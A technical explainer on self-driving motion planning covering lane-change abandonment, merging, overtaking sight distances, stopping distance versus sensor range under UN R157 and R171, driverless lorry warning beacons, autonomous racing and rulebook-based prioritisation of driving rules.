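A gap can close after the car has started to change lanes. A driver approaching from behind in the new lane may speed up, the vehicle ahead in that lane may brake, or a driver two lanes over may head for the same space. The planner then has to either complete the lane change or return the car to its original lane, and the better choice depends mainly on how far across the car already is.

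If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car keeps its sideways acceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the limit systems should aim for under R157, a lane change takes 3.7 seconds. The car speeds up sideways for the first half of that time and slows down for the second. A car 1.9 metres wide starts with 0.8 metres between its side and the line.

If the planner abandons a lane change within 0.9 seconds of starting it, the car can stop moving sideways before it reaches the line, and other drivers may hardly notice. At 1.3 seconds, the tyres reach the line. At 1.9 seconds, the car is halfway across and moving sideways at its fastest. If it slows that movement as gently as it began, it ends up in the middle of the new lane. Steering back three times as hard returns it to the old lane in 2.4 seconds, which is longer than the 1.9 seconds needed to finish the lane change.

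A planner should make its last careful check before the tyres reach the lane line. After that, returning to the old lane makes sense only if finishing the manoeuvre would cause a crash. The old lane may no longer be free, since the driver behind tends to close up as soon as the car starts to leave. An approaching driver who sees the car pull out may also swerve round it into the lane it is returning to.

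Stopping between lanes is worse still, because the car blocks both. R157 lets a car start an ordinary lane change only if the system expects to complete it before traffic brings the car to a standstill. If the car gets stuck across the line anyway, it should finish the lane change or return to its original lane at the next opportunity. R157 allows the system to abandon a lane change when the situation requires it, but the car has to end up in one lane.

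Lane-change conflicts with a vehicle two lanes over are easier to prevent than to resolve. R157 requires the system to assess whether that vehicle might move into the same gap, based on the vehicle's indicator, its motion and the surrounding traffic. If the sensors cannot read indicators in some area, the car generally may not start a lane change while another vehicle is there. Such conflicts remain difficult in practice, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a section of the owner's manual, lists simultaneous lane changes among the situations in which the driver may have to intervene.

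A car that has to reach the hard shoulder because of a fault is allowed to make other drivers brake a little harder, which is usually less risky than stopping in a lane of fast traffic. For a lane change during a minimal risk manoeuvre, R157 accepts braking of 3.7 metres per second squared. It also drops the 0.4-second delay if the indicator has been on for three seconds and the car has visibly moved sideways for one. Together, these changes cut the distance in the earlier example from 119 metres to about 95.

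### Merging before the lane ends

Suppose a car enters a 300-metre acceleration lane at 20 metres per second, and traffic on the motorway is moving at 30. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 5 seconds and 125 metres to match that speed. Moving across takes another 3.7 seconds, or 112 metres. This leaves 63 metres, so the planner can spend at most 2.1 seconds waiting for a gap.

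Braking to a stop from 30 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared also takes about 112 metres. So the car has to start merging or braking when 112 metres of lane remain. If it starts to merge and the gap closes a second later, it can no longer stop at that rate before the lane ends.

Stopping avoids an immediate crash but makes the merge much harder. From a standstill, the car needs 15 seconds to reach 30 metres per second. In that time it covers 225 metres, while a vehicle on the motorway covers 450. The car can join without making anyone slow down, and with a one-second gap at the end, only if the next vehicle is at least 255 metres, or 8.5 seconds, away. If 1,350 vehicles an hour arrive at random, the average wait for such a gap is about 53 seconds. Drivers coming down the slip road may also not expect a stationary car at the end of it.

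Early in a merging lane, the planner loses little by rejecting a gap because a better one may come. Near the end, rejecting a gap may mean a stop and a long wait, so a planner that only minimises a cost function will accept smaller and smaller gaps. Engineers can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum gap. The end of the lane is a good reason to ask another driver to slow down, but that driver still needs the same distance to brake. R171 lets the system make other drivers slow down when a lane is ending or traffic is dense, but keeps the limit on their deceleration at 3 metres per second squared.

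A car that matches the speed of the traffic also has difficulty reaching a different gap, because it stays beside the same one. If vehicles are 60 metres apart and the car travels at 27 metres per second, 3 metres per second slower than they do, it takes 20 seconds to drop back by one gap. In that time it covers 540 metres, far more than the length of the lane. The planner should therefore choose a gap while the car is still on the slip road, and adjust the acceleration so that the car arrives beside that gap.

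#### Getting others to make room

If no gap is long enough for a car to merge, another driver has to open one. Suppose traffic is moving at 25 metres per second with 30 metres between bumpers. The merging car is 5 metres long and needs one second, or 25 metres, both in front and behind, so it needs 55 metres and the gap is 25 metres too short. If the driver behind the gap slows by 4 metres per second, the gap takes about six seconds to become long enough, and the merging car travels 156 metres in that time. Slowing by only 2 metres per second doubles the time. A request made 100 metres before the end of the lane therefore comes too late, even if the other driver is willing to make room.

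The planner makes this request with the car's lights and movements. It switches on the indicator, which R171 generally requires at least three seconds before the manoeuvre, brings the car level with the chosen gap and moves towards the line without crossing it. If it then measures that the gap is growing, the car moves across. If not, there is still time to try the gap behind or brake. This is a contingency plan like the one at the roundabout, and the branch the car follows depends on the other driver's reaction.

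Whether other drivers cooperate depends partly on local rules. Germany's traffic code requires drivers to alternate when a lane of their road ends, but gives motorway traffic priority over vehicles joining from a slip road. A planner that has learned to expect other drivers to let it in where a lane ends would be too confident when joining a motorway. Tesla's manual lists merging onto busy, fast roads among the situations that may need the driver.

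### The distance needed to overtake

The main danger when overtaking on a two-way road is oncoming traffic. A car at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) gains 5.6 metres per second on a lorry at 70 km/h (19.4 metres per second). If the car pulls out 25 metres behind the lorry and returns to its lane 25 metres in front of it, it has to gain 71 metres, including the lengths of the lorry (16.5 metres) and the car (4.5 metres). That takes 12.8 seconds.

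In that time, the car travels 320 metres. An oncoming car at 90 km/h covers another 320, so the road has to be clear for 640 metres when the car pulls out, and even then the two cars meet just as the manoeuvre ends. A two-second margin adds 100 metres. If the car has been following the lorry at 70 km/h and first has to accelerate, at 2 metres per second squared, the distance without the margin rises from 640 to about 700 metres.

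The speed of the vehicle ahead makes a large difference. With the same 25-metre gaps and oncoming traffic at 90 km/h:

| Vehicle to pass | Car's speed | Time | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist at 18 km/h | 50 km/h | 6.3 s | 250 m |
| Tractor with trailer (12 m) at 30 km/h | 70 km/h | 6.0 s | 270 m |
| Lorry at 70 km/h | 100 km/h | 8.5 s | 450 m |
| Lorry at 70 km/h | 90 km/h | 12.8 s | 640 m |

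Long-range automotive radar and lidar typically detect a car at around 200 to 300 metres. Waymo says its sensors reach up to 500 metres. With a range of 300 metres, passing the cyclist or the tractor is just about possible, but an oncoming car at 90 km/h would come into range only six seconds before meeting the overtaking car. Even 500 metres would be too short for the pass at 90 km/h. A person with good eyesight can see a car at 640 metres on a straight road, though people are bad at judging the speed of a distant oncoming car.

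Hills, bends and the lorry itself also often hide the road well short of the sensors' maximum range. Going faster shortens the manoeuvre, as the table shows, but a planner that obeys a 90 km/h limit cannot use that option.

#### Pulling out without being sure of finishing

A planner could operate with less range if it could start an overtake and abandon it when an oncoming car appeared. After 7.5 seconds, the front of the car is level with the front of the lorry, and finishing the overtake takes another 5.3 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared until the car is 10 metres behind the lorry also takes 5.3 seconds, and the car then needs more time to steer back in. From about this point, finishing is at least as quick as dropping back.

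Finishing from there requires 266 metres of clear road, so sensors with a range of 300 metres would in theory be enough, with 0.7 seconds to spare. However, the car can drop back only if there is still space behind the lorry, and a following driver may have filled it. The car would also have slowed to about 14 km/h by the time it was far enough back. Any error in the estimated speed of the oncoming car could reduce the 0.7-second margin. Even if it never hit anyone, a car using such a planner would regularly meet oncoming drivers in their own lane.

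R171 does not permit this approach for assisted cars. Before the car crosses into another lane to pass an obstruction, the system must confirm that it has enough space and time and that no oncoming road user would prevent it from returning to its lane.

### Recent overtaking planners

*MDP-Based High-Level Decision-Making for Combining Safety and Optimality* (Wang, Jiang and Chen, 2025) models overtaking as a Markov decision process. This is simpler than the POMDP described for roundabouts because it assumes the planner knows the full situation. The car is always in one of three states: following its lane, waiting or overtaking. Lane following carries no penalty, and waiting carries a larger penalty than overtaking.

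When the car gets too close to a slower vehicle, the planner can no longer choose lane following and must either overtake or wait. It overtakes if it can keep every other vehicle outside an ellipse around the car, both now and at each later step it considers. It decides again every second and can abandon an overtake that has already begun.

Two simulated overtaking runs end without a collision. In one, the vehicle ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second and three cars are approaching in the other lane at 24. The self-driving car pulls out after one second, abandons the attempt after four, follows for five seconds and tries again once the oncoming cars have passed. In the other, a slow-moving oncoming car suddenly accelerates, and the planner abandons a second attempt as well.

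The first of these attempts looks less safe on closer inspection. The nearest oncoming car starts 300 metres away. If the overtaking car starts at position zero and holds roughly 26 metres per second, the two cars are about 100 metres apart when it abandons the attempt. They would meet in about two seconds, while a gentle lane change takes 3.7 seconds. A real oncoming driver would probably have braked hard by then.

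In another run, all the traffic goes the same way, and a fast vehicle joins from a side road while the car is changing lanes. The planner returns the car to its original lane, and time to collision never falls below 5 seconds. A rule-based planner from earlier work tries to get clear by accelerating, and its time to collision drops to 0.04 seconds. This is a good demonstration of the value of abandoning a lane change, though it is a single scene that the researchers designed.

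The planner was tested only in simulation, with perfect knowledge of other vehicles' positions and speeds and a car that followed every plan exactly. Planning ten steps ahead took up to one second of computing, which is all the time available between decisions. Those ten steps cover ten seconds, less than the 12.8 seconds needed in the lorry example.

#### Choosing the lane and the steering together

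Leng, Yu and colleagues use hybrid model predictive control in *Seamless Overtaking Maneuvers for Automated Driving*, which lets them choose the lane in the same optimisation as steering and acceleration. Ordinary model predictive control needs a separate step to choose the lane first.

It does this with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose δ = 1 should mean that some quantity x is zero or less. The planner adds two constraints:

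x ≤ M(1 − δ) and x ≥ ε + (m − ε)δ

M and m are the largest and smallest values x can take, and ε is a tiny positive number. If δ is 1, the first constraint becomes x ≤ 0. If δ is 0, the second becomes x ≥ ε, so x is positive. With enough of these binary variables, rules such as "if the car is in this lane, keep this far from that vehicle" can be written as ordinary inequalities, and the solver can compare both lanes using the same cost function.

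The planner also surrounds each vehicle with a risk field, a penalty that rises as the self-driving car gets closer. Leng and colleagues use eye-tracking data from a driving simulator to lower this penalty where the other driver is likely to be looking. Drivers gave 58% of their attention to the windscreen and 21% to the left mirror, so the penalty is lower for moving in ahead of a driver than for moving in where the driver could see the car only in a mirror. This makes the car more likely to use gaps that people use, but a driver who is facing forward may still be thinking about something else.

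They tested the planner on 100 lane changes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives with a simulator:

| Planner | Successful lane changes | Score for avoiding at-fault collisions | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 87 of 100 | 0.913 | 77 ms |
| Ordinary predictive control | 74 of 100 | 0.912 | 43 ms |
| PlanTF, a learned planner | 56 of 100 | 0.809 | 152 ms |

The hybrid planner completed more lane changes than ordinary predictive control but was no better at avoiding collisions. On several kinds of deliberately difficult scenes, the learned planner scored best overall, with 0.757 against 0.690 for the hybrid. The other vehicles in these tests replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the planner negotiates for space.

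Leng and colleagues also drove a real car at a Tongji University test site. In one test, the car had a target speed of 50 km/h but was behind a vehicle doing 16 km/h, with another doing 10 km/h in the next lane. It followed the vehicle ahead until the gap between the two vehicles was long enough, then changed lanes and passed. In the other test, on a three-lane bend, it reached 36 km/h and chose the empty lane. The surrounding vehicles sent their exact positions to the planning computer, and none came from the opposite direction. The tests show that the method can run on a car in real time, but the speeds were well below those that make rural overtaking dangerous.

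### Which deployed systems use the oncoming lane

R171 forbids assisted lane changes into a lane for oncoming traffic, except to go round an obstruction, such as a parked vehicle, or to pass a very slow road user. The system may not cross into the oncoming lane to pass general traffic moving at an appropriate speed. Sensor range suggests a similar limit, under which the system could pass cyclists and tractors but not a lorry moving at an appropriate speed.

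Tesla's supervised FSD can use the oncoming lane to pass obstructions. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Supervised Tackles Dutch Roads With Opposite-Lane Maneuvers* (2026), a post on an accessory seller's blog, describes a clip that Tesla released in July 2026. On a narrow Dutch road, the car gave way to oncoming traffic and cyclists, passed construction vehicles using the opposite lane and returned to its own lane without the driver steering. Tesla chose the clip, so it does not show how often the system succeeds.

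Daily Dot's *‘One of the most horrific drives’* (2024) describes an earlier video in which a Tesla on FSD crossed a double yellow line to pass a cyclist while a police car was coming the other way. The driver grabbed the wheel and steered back into the lane. The software has changed a good deal since then, but Tesla's manual still warns that drivers may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars.

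Waymo's driverless cars also use the oncoming lane to pass double-parked vehicles at city speeds. Overtaking a lorry on a rural road is much harder. Tesla's description of FSD for European regulators mentions lane changes, merging and moving over for objects, but not overtaking against oncoming traffic. None of the five exemptions from R171 that Tesla requests would lift the ban on such overtaking.

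## Driving at high speed

Lane changes and overtaking depend mostly on the difference in speed between vehicles. A motorway planner also has to allow for stationary obstacles, such as the end of a queue or a broken-down lorry, for which that difference is the car's full speed.

### Stopping distance and sensor range

A car's stopping distance is

d = vρ + v² ÷ 2b

where v is its speed, ρ the delay between an object coming into range and the brakes taking hold, and b the deceleration. At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), with a delay of half a second:

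| | Dry road, 6 m/s² | Slippery road, 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Before braking | 16 m | 16 m |
| While braking | 82 m | 163 m |
| Total (rounded) | 97 m | 179 m |

At 35 mph, the total stopping distance on a dry road is only 28 metres. At high speed, even a small shortfall in detection distance can lead to a damaging collision. A car that first detects a stationary lorry at 80 metres instead of 97 hits it at 32 mph, because a braking car covers most of its stopping distance while it is still going fast.

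The formula assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. *A Tentacle-Based Motion Planning Algorithm for Automated Vehicles* (Li, 2025) limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to keep passengers comfortable, and holds sideways jerk below 2 metres per second cubed. A planner has to exceed such comfort limits in an emergency, because if it applied the same limit to braking, the brakes would take 3 seconds to build up to 6 metres per second squared and the car would need 142 metres to stop.

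Turned round, the formula gives the highest speed at which a car can stop within its sensor range R:

v = √(b²ρ² + 2bR) − bρ

| Sensor range | Top speed, dry road | Top speed, slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 83 km/h |
| 150 m | 142 km/h | 103 km/h |
| 200 m | 166 km/h | 119 km/h |

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs level 3 lane changes, contains a similar table. It assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared and requires a forward range of 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. Braking from 130 km/h takes 130 of those 150 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or about half a second, for detection and planning.

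R157 acknowledges that no car can achieve these figures in all conditions, and requires the system to lower its top speed to suit its actual range and braking. Range is easier to monitor than braking, because the system may not be able to detect how slippery the road is until a tyre slips.

The road can also shorten the car's view. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres and a solid barrier 5 metres to the inside of the car's line, the car can see about 141 metres along its lane, even if its lidar reaches 300 metres. On the slippery road, that limits the car to about 100 km/h.

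### Grip shared between braking and steering

A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which it can use for braking, for steering or for some of each. The usual approximation is a circle:

√(aₓ² + aᵧ²) ≤ A

where aₓ is the braking, aᵧ the sideways acceleration and A the most the tyres can deliver. If A is 8 metres per second squared, a car that brakes at 6 has 5.3 left for steering. If A is 3, a car that brakes at 3 cannot steer at all.

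Following the bend of 500-metre radius at 70 mph requires 2 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration. On a dry road, this hardly reduces the grip available for braking. On the slippery road, it leaves only 2.3 metres per second squared for braking at first. The stopping distance grows from 179 to about 194 metres, even though more grip becomes available for braking as the car slows. A planner that checks braking and steering against separate limits would approve a trajectory that requires more grip than the tyres have.

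### Small obstacles and swerving

Sensor ranges usually refer to objects the size of a vehicle or a person. R157's approval tests check the declared range with a road user, which is much easier to detect than a piece of tyre. Lidar beams that are 0.1 degrees apart are 26 centimetres apart at 150 metres, so a block of wood 15 centimetres high can lie between two of them. At 50 metres, they are 9 centimetres apart, so at least one will hit the block.

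If the car is 50 metres from the block at 70 mph, braking alone would still leave it doing 53 mph on impact. Swerving might work. If the car has to move 2 metres sideways and accelerates sideways at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.9 seconds. Including the half-second delay, it travels 44 metres down the road before it has moved that far. It then needs another 0.9 seconds and another 2 metres to stop moving sideways, so it ends up roughly one lane over.

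The distance needed to swerve grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. With these values, swerving needs less room than braking once the car is travelling faster than about 39 km/h. On a slippery road, the advantage of swerving is in theory even greater, but a small error in the estimated grip then puts the car into a slide.

Under R157, a car may swerve across a lane marking to avoid a collision only if its sensors cover the front, side and rear well enough, the swerve is at least as safe as braking, and no driver in the other lane has to brake unmanageably hard. If the hazard was within the car's detection range before it became urgent, the system should aim to brake early enough that it doesn't need to swerve.

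The planner can also keep the car in its lane and drive over the object. This is the best choice for a plastic bag, and often for a thin strip of rubber, but a bad one for a brick. At 50 metres, the car has 1.6 seconds to identify the object.

### False braking

Software that brakes for anything that might be solid can cause a crash on a motorway, although in a town it would mostly annoy people.

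If the software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle at 70 mph and brakes at 6 metres per second squared for two seconds, the car slows by 12 metres per second. If the driver behind brakes just as hard, but 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 12 × 1.5 = 18 metres. A driver who was one second (31 metres) behind has 13 metres left, but one who was half a second (16 metres) behind hits the car. A driver one second behind also hits it if they take three seconds to react.

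Milder false braking can do harm further back. R157 uses the term "string instability" for a disturbance that grows as it passes from one vehicle to the next. If the car slows by 3 metres per second and each driver behind slows by 15% more than the one ahead, the tenth driver behind it slows by about 12 metres per second. R157 therefore requires that when the car's following distance becomes too short, for instance because someone cuts in, the car restores it without harsh braking unless there is an emergency.

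A longer sensor range gives the planner more time to check a detection. A car at 70 mph that detects something 150 metres ahead on a dry road has 53 metres, or 1.7 seconds, before it must brake at 6 metres per second squared. At 20 planning cycles a second, that allows more than 30 further chances to check the object, during which the car can ease off the accelerator with little disruption to anyone. On the slippery road there is no time to check, because the car should have started braking before the object came into range. The speed limits in the table above are upper limits, because a car driving at them has to brake for every doubtful detection.

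### Minimal risk manoeuvres

A car also needs a way to stop when its driving system fails. Under R157, a level 3 system first prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre after at least ten seconds. After a severe failure, it starts the manoeuvre immediately. The system switches on the hazard lights and is meant to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 70 mph takes 122 metres and nearly 8 seconds.

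Stopping is the obvious safe choice on a city street, but much less so in a motorway lane. If a car stands for 20 minutes in a lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour, about 400 drivers have to notice it in time. If one driver in 10,000 fails to, the chance of a crash is about 4%.

Suppose instead that the fault has only cut the sensor range from 200 metres to 100, and the next exit is 3 kilometres away. At 80 km/h, the car can still stop within that range even on the slippery road, according to the table, and it reaches the exit in just over two minutes. Even if the fault made a crash a thousand times more likely than the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, the risk of a crash over those 3 kilometres would be less than 0.4%.

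But if the car has completely lost its forward view or its brakes are failing, it should stop as soon as possible. The system therefore has to diagnose the fault before deciding whether to stop immediately, and the computer it uses for the diagnosis may be the one that has just failed. This is one reason driverless cars carry backup computers and power supplies.

The hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but a car in the far lane of a three-lane motorway needs three lane changes to reach it. If each takes 3 seconds of signalling and 3.7 seconds of movement, the car covers 630 metres at 70 mph before it brakes to a stop. The whole manoeuvre takes about 750 metres and 28 seconds, during which the car needs working steering, brakes and power, and sensors that cover the sides and rear. It also needs data showing that there is a shoulder, since many bridges and roadworks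 have none.

R157 makes this easier by allowing a gap of half a second, instead of one, to an approaching vehicle when the car moves towards a slower lane or the shoulder. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop across the line. The car should normally not begin a lane change in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre, which gives other drivers time to notice that something is wrong.

### Driverless lorries

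All these distances are longer for a lorry. GlobalAutoRegs lists an amendment that extends R157 to heavy vehicles and applies the minimum braking deceleration that UN rules set for them, 5 metres per second squared. If a lorry just meets that minimum and its air brakes take an extra half-second to build up pressure, it needs 129 metres to stop from 70 mph on a dry road, 32 more than the car. At 60 km/h, R157 requires an automated car to stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and a lorry or bus to stay at least 2.4 seconds behind.

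Swerving is less useful for a lorry, because a high, heavy load can tip it over before the tyres lose their grip. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2025 supplement to R157 allows heavy lorries and coaches to change lanes only where the target lane has a speed limit for every type of vehicle. This excludes stretches of German motorway without a speed limit.

A stopped lorry also has to warn the traffic behind it. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American lorries, requires the driver to put out reflective triangles or flares within ten minutes. A driverless lorry has nobody on board to do this. Aurora, which runs driverless freight lorries, and Waymo asked to use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead.

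FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. Its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) explains that the proposal left the design of the beacons too open, and that the evidence was too limited for an exemption covering every company in the country. One study tested 48 people on a track. In the other, Aurora observed more than 7,000 vehicles passing on a motorway in Texas and found that similar proportions of drivers responded to beacons and to triangles. Neither report described the weather.

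Aurora then used the beacons under a temporary waiver and applied again. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), 34 lorries drove more than 500,000 miles in three months, and none was in a collision while stopped with its beacons on. This is weaker evidence than the mileage suggests, because the beacons were on for nearly 10 hours in total. Having no collisions in 10 hours is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one every three or four hours.

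In October 2026, FMCSA granted a five-year exemption that lets certain Level 4 autonomous lorries use warning beacons instead of triangles. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, lists the conditions. The beacons must have redundant power and come on within five minutes, and the lorries may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Operators must report each year, and within five days of certain crashes. If 2,000 lorries stopped as often as Aurora's 34 did, those reports would cover nearly 600 hours of beacon use every three months.

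An association of independent lorry drivers opposed the exemption. One public comment quoted by CDLLife objected that a beacon on the cab cannot warn drivers further up the road. A triangle 30 metres behind the lorry gives a driver at 70 mph about one extra second, and possibly much more if the lorry has stopped just beyond a bend or the top of a hill. But a beacon can come on as soon as the lorry stops, and nobody has to walk along the motorway to set it up. Ten minutes are allowed for placing triangles, and 200 vehicles may pass in one lane in that time.

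Driverless freight is still small but growing. In April 2026 Aurora had 109 heavy lorries and expected more than 200 with level 4 systems by the end of the year. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that California has begun issuing permits to test heavy driverless lorries, with Aurora and Kodiak among the first to receive them. The Teamsters union has sued the state over the rules.

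### From 60 to 130 km/h

R157 originally allowed level 3 systems to drive at up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited them to motorway traffic jams. In September 2020 Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs records that most of the countries that commented were fairly supportive, while Switzerland opposed the speed. The higher limit took effect in January 2023.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, automated lane keeping systems may be used only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. A system that goes above 60 km/h needs a longer sensor range. It must also be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, because stopping in the lane becomes more dangerous as traffic gets faster.

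Some of R157's other requirements weaken as speed rises. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. Above that speed, the system only needs strategies to reduce the risk. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid hitting it only if there is room to do so by braking at 6 metres per second squared after a 0.35-second delay. If the car is travelling at 130 km/h and the other vehicle at 80 km/h, that requires a gap of at least 21 metres.

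Carmakers have made little use of the new limit. Mercedes came closest to it with Drive Pilot, which reached 95 km/h in Germany. The American version was limited to 40 mph and worked only in clear daylight on certain motorways, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked only up to 60 km/h. In February 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that these were the only two such systems on sale and that both companies were dropping them from their revised models. S&P Global (2026) reports that Stellantis shelved its own system in 2025.

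The reasons were largely commercial. At 95 km/h, R157 requires a forward range of only about 83 metres, which good sensors can easily achieve. But BMW's head of development said that demand was too low to make level 3 profitable, and Stellantis also cited the difficulty of validation. Buyers were paying thousands of euros for a system that handed control back whenever the traffic cleared or the weather worsened, and the manufacturer still had to prove that the system could drive safely without the driver's help.

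### Evidence from racing

Driverless racing cars go much faster than any of these products. In 2022 a car built for the Indy Autonomous Challenge, an American competition for university teams, reached 192 mph (309 km/h) on a runway in Florida. Most of the challenge's races are on ovals. *From Zero to High-Speed Racing* (2025) describes one team's software, which uses radar to follow other cars and model predictive control to steer.

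The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) uses a Formula 1 circuit, where cars also have to brake hard and turn both ways. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes the software from the Technical University of Munich that won the first season in 2024. The team's car reached about 70 metres per second (250 km/h) and accelerations of around 20 metres per second squared. Its best lap time was within 10% of professional racing driver Daniil Kvyat's.

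The planner samples and scores candidate trajectories, similar to the one used to pass the cyclist, and also produces an emergency trajectory. It plans 4 seconds ahead, which would be just long enough to stop from top speed if the car could brake at a constant 20 metres per second squared. A road car at 70 mph needs nearly 6 seconds to stop on a dry road and 11 on a slippery one, so its planner has to plan further ahead despite the lower speed.

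In one two-car contest, the Munich car hit its rival. Its software had predicted that the rival would head for the inside of the corner and planned to follow it through, but the rival braked earlier than expected. The planner received only one predicted trajectory for each opponent. A road planner that relied on a single forecast of the car in front would have the same weakness, which RSS following distances are meant to guard against.

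The team's grip map is probably the most useful idea for public roads. It divides the track into cells and gives each one a multiplier for the car's normal acceleration limits, because grip commonly varies by 50% around a circuit. The two columns of the stopping-distance table differ only by a multiplier of 0.5. The team also assumed less grip away from the usual racing line, where dirt collects, and a planner for public roads could do the same for a hard shoulder. The team built its map from repeated laps of one track. Cars in a fleet could instead pool their measurements of a motorway, though ice can make such a map wrong overnight.

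Hoffmann and colleagues also improved how their controller represents the grip shared by braking and steering. The controller previously approximated the circle with a diamond, which is easier to compute but too cautious. With a limit of 8 metres per second squared and braking at 6, the diamond leaves 2 for steering, although the tyres could deliver 5.3. The controller now uses a regular octagon, which leaves 4.8. On a track this improves lap times, and on a road it could let a car steer round an obstacle while braking.

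Other parts of the system also depend on the circuit. The software predicts opponents' movements by assuming they want to take the fastest line round the track, and race control can order cars to slow down. If driving autonomously is no longer safe, the car applies all its brakes and points its wheels straight ahead. A circuit has run-off areas for cars that leave the track. On the motorway bend with a 500-metre radius, a car that went straight on would cross into the next lane or onto the shoulder after about 28 metres, which takes less than a second at 70 mph.

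## When driving rules and aims conflict

A planner has to avoid other vehicles, obey signs, make way for the police and get its passengers to their destination. Usually some trajectory satisfies all of these aims. When none does, the planner has to sacrifice something, and its engineers have to decide beforehand what. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Keeping to the limit and matching the traffic can each make a crash more likely.

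### How small penalties outweigh a large one

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at a red light that will last another 40 seconds, and its planner uses a weighted cost function. Running the light carries a penalty of 100 points. Each second of delay adds 1 point, plus half a point per second for every vehicle stuck behind the car.

| | Red light | Own delay | Vehicles behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
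| Wait, two vehicles behind | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Wait, four vehicles behind | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Drive on | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The car waits at a red light when two vehicles are behind it but runs the light when there are four, because the half-point penalty for delaying other vehicles adds up with each second and each vehicle. The penalty looked harmless, and no engineer intended avoiding delays to take priority over obeying a traffic signal.

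If the red-light penalty were raised to 1,000 points, the car with four vehicles behind it would obey shorter red lights but still run any that lasted more than about five and a half minutes.

Weights can guarantee that a rule takes priority if the minor penalties have an upper limit. If the planner adds up penalties over only the next eight seconds and never counts more than ten vehicles, waiting adds at most 48 points, so a penalty of 100 for running a red light always outweighs it. But an engineer who later lengthens the plan or adds a new penalty can break this guarantee without changing the red-light penalty.

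Rules that a car can break to varying degrees are harder to enforce. If the penalty for crossing a solid line is 100 points per metre, saving a single point elsewhere is enough to justify crossing it by nearly a centimetre. A higher penalty makes the violation smaller but doesn't rule it out.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe an alternative that they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. A rule is a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number, r(x), for how badly that outcome violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules together with their priorities. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

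for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

The car may choose an outcome that is worse on one rule only if it is better on a more important one. If the red-light rule ranks above delay and courtesy, the car will not drive through a red light just because the queue is long.

Rules ranked in a single list from top to bottom form a lexicographic order. The planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Rules can also have equal rank, and engineers may then merge them into a weighted sum. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats a weighted cost function as a rulebook in which all the rules have equal rank. A planner can therefore use strict priorities for safety and weights for comfort.

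Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to what happens once a car has to break a rule. If the rule for a 45 km/h limit scores only "kept" or "broken", a car that has to exceed the limit for a moment gets the same score whether or not it slows down again. If the rule scores the time spent above the limit, the car gets a better score the sooner it slows down. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes as hard as it can.

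A rulebook can also leave some priorities open. Censi and colleagues consider a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: carry on up to the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: cross the line and pass | No | Yes | No |
| d: cross the line and take a longer path | No | Yes | No |

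Suppose avoiding a blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest, with no ranking between lane keeping and clearance. Trajectory a is the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter, but the rulebook does not determine whether b or c is better. The car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and crosses the line if clearance ranks higher. Planning tests for the company's research car, a Renault Zoe, produced both results.

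Censi and colleagues want regulators, after a public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and manufacturers to set the rest. They regard only the top priority, the safety of people, as beyond discussion. In 2019 their production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups.

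### The drawbacks of a strict order

When rules are strictly ranked, even a tiny difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on the rules below it. If the light in the earlier example is stuck on red, the car will wait until someone intervenes. Engineers can write an exception for broken lights, but only if they anticipate the problem.

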